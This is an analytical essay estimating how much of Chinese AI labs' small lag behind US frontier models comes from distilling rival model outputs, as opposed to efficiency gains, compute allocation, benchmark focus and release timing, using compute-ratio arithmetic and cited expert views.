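Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 operations and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24, or 11 times fewer. K2.5 came out almost six months later and scored nearly as well on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. If training methods become ten times more efficient each year, they would have improved about threefold in that time, which leaves a factor of 3.8 of the compute gap unexplained.

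Moonshot's unexplained advantage may not come from copying, because differences in skill between developers can produce one as large. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, which came out four weeks before GPT-5 and scored 147.4. The same calculation gives OpenAI an unexplained advantage of about sixfold over xAI, and nobody thinks that OpenAI got it by distilling Grok. The compute estimates for both models are speculative, but Epoch AI considers Grok 4 inefficient for its size.

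Followers also improve their methods in ways that leaders may not have matched. Moonshot reported a 2.5-fold efficiency gain between Kimi K2 and K3. That would account for most of a 2.7-fold factor if none of it came from copying and the leaders hadn't made similar gains, though they surely made some.

Followers may also use a larger share of their compute for final training runs. If R is a ratio of total research compute, MiniMax's larger share accounts for a factor of 2.4 relative to OpenAI, or about 1.3 excluding MiniMax's video models.

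Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for a company that has money but can't get enough chips, since the company buys outputs generated on the provider's chips. A ratio that counts only the follower's own chips then overstates its disadvantage. Access to the leader's model would provide this benefit even if the model were no better than the follower's own.

Followers buy training tasks as well as answers from rivals' models. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that a few leading American developers pay enormous sums for new RL environments, which followers buy later at a steep discount. Like copying, these purchases help followers more than leaders, but they don't require querying a rival's model. Lambert thinks people who mainly credit distillation for Chinese progress overlook this.

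Some of the apparent closeness may come from the tests used to measure it. Lambert presumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because appearing close to the frontier helps them, and notes that open models are far behind on less familiar tests such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2. Lambert also calls it naive to think that benchmark focus explains all of the closeness, since the models are strong in use. In the table above, when G is 10, the leftover factor falls from 4.6 to 1.8 if the lag is nine months, as measured on private benchmarks, rather than four.

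The leftover factor also depends on how long developers wait to release finished models. The formula predicts when the leader finished training a comparable model, while the measured lags start when that model went on sale. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they estimate that Anthropic's Mythos model was ready about 114 days before the public release of Fable 5. If a leader typically waits 114 days and a follower waits 30, a four-month lag between releases means a lag of almost seven months between finished models. With R = G = 10, this lowers the leftover factor from 4.6 to 2.7.

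The simple calculation could also underestimate how much copying is worth. It assumes that the leader's methods reach the follower immediately. If they arrive three months late, the follower's disadvantage is about 18-fold instead of tenfold. With G at 50, explaining a four-month lag then takes a factor of 4.8 instead of 2.7.

Comparing performance across subjects might separate the effect of copying from other factors. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that American models refuse many requests about hacking and dangerous chemistry or biology, so a follower can't easily collect training data on those subjects. If copying matters, followers should be weakest there. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and four overall, which fits that prediction. If copying explained the whole difference, it would close the compute gap by a factor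 of about 1.6 to 2.3, depending on whether G is 10 or 50.

That is a weak test, because developers also choose how much to invest in each skill. AISI's results complicate it further, because the followers' lag in cybersecurity narrowed from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven months in mid-2026, even though copying is supposed to be difficult in that field. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1 as an example of a Chinese model that is not simply an inferior copy.

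### Is copying central or minor?

The American security agencies consider distillation the core of the accused companies' AI development. Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, warned that these campaigns "threaten to close the gap", according to MeriTalk. Michael Kratsios was more skeptical of the results in the April White House memo. He argued that companies that build on distillation should have little confidence in their models because American developers are getting better at stopping it, Axios reports. He also wrote that the copies match the originals only on "select benchmarks". If that is right, copying closes much less of the gap in capability than benchmark scores suggest.

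CNAS cites people in Chinese AI to support the agencies' view. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread. CNAS adds that once a Chinese company makes a distilled model public, other Chinese developers can distill from it. Those developers could therefore benefit from American models' outputs without sending requests to an American company.

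Lambert disagrees about the size of the effect, saying in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that copied outputs mainly seed a model's reasoning during fine-tuning. A typical dataset has on the order of a million prompts, and writing good prompts is often harder than getting the answers. Much work follows, including filtering, more data generation and extensive RL. Using a model like Fable 5 as a judge throughout RL would cost too much and give only a modest gain.

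Lambert thinks copying could still help in new fields such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead on a benchmark called CritPt. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 came too late for K3 to have been trained on its outputs. Moonshot's Randy Xia put the interval between the two models at 15 days, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts it at 37, which matches Raschka's dates. Even 37 days would leave little time for anything beyond fine-tuning.

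Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, goes further and predicts that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese developers. Millidge works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, and so has direct experience with the practice and some interest in defending it. Millidge argues that Western developers also distill, but from human experts they pay, while Chinese developers get similar data from Western models because that is much cheaper and easier. Like Kevin Xu, Millidge thinks China could supply its own experts if necessary.

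Millidge also argues that a weak starting point rarely limits RL. The harder problems are building varied environments that a model can't exploit, reducing errors in the automatic checks, and handling rollouts from slightly outdated versions of the model. A rival's reasoning traces don't solve any of these problems, although a rival's model can help write environments.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The agencies describe how heavily the companies use distillation, while Millidge predicts what would happen if they lost it. A company can rely on distillation every day and still replace it within a few months. Cost is harder to reconcile. If human experts replace distillation, the follower spends more money and time rather than more compute, so the saving from distillation doesn't appear in R.

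An effect that Millidge would call minor can still be worth a large factor in compute. If losing access would put followers two months further behind, copying is worth a 1.5-fold increase in compute when G is 10 and a 1.9-fold increase when G is 50. A government would see two more months as important when the total lag is four months.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese developers stay close through talent, gaps in the export controls and distillation, and that closing off the last two could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months. Under the formula, stopping distillation can't produce that lead alone. With R = 10 and no copying, the lag is 12 months when G is 10 and about seven when G is 50.

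The rest would have to come from a wider compute gap. Anthropic cites a study in which tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, barely more than the tenfold gap used here. It also cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. If Chinese developers had nothing else, R would be at least 50, and the predicted lag would be between 12 and 20 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, but judging by its figures, chips seem to account for more of the lead than copying does.

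### What could change the estimate

How much compute copying saves depends on RL's share of the total. R1's post-training used such a small share that copying could have saved DeepSeek almost no direct compute. Suppose instead that RL takes as much compute as pretraining, and copied traces let a follower skip a quarter of it. The follower then saves an eighth of the total, which reduces its compute by a factor of 1.14. Skipping all of the RL would reduce it by a factor of 2, but a developer can't replace its own model's rollouts with a rival's.

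Savings on experiments could be greater. Development took 82% of the compute for Ai2's Olmo 3, so a follower with the same split that skipped half of its experiments would save 41%, reducing its total compute by a factor of 1.7. As RL runs grow, copying can replace more compute in absolute terms, but it probably replaces a smaller share. Lambert expects the share to keep falling and thinks distillation was more valuable before developers scaled up RL.

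Leaders could also widen the gap by withholding their best models. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* attributed much of K3's apparent catch-up to American developers holding back stronger models. Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 around 1 September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it 64 days later. Withholding may explain much of K3's apparent catch-up in July, but it doesn't explain the short lag in November.

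The formula also assumes that the leader and the follower improve at the same rate. That may stop being true as AI systems do more AI research, because a leader can run more copies of a better model on its own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the effect as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected it to grow within a few years.

Suppose a follower is four months behind when G is 50, and AI research assistants then raise the leader's G to 100 while the follower's stays at 50. Even if the follower copies as effectively as before, the lag grows to 5.2 months after a year and 7.0 after two. The follower could limit this growth by using the leader's models as research assistants too. Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers already do this, and blocking it would require distinguishing it from ordinary programming work.
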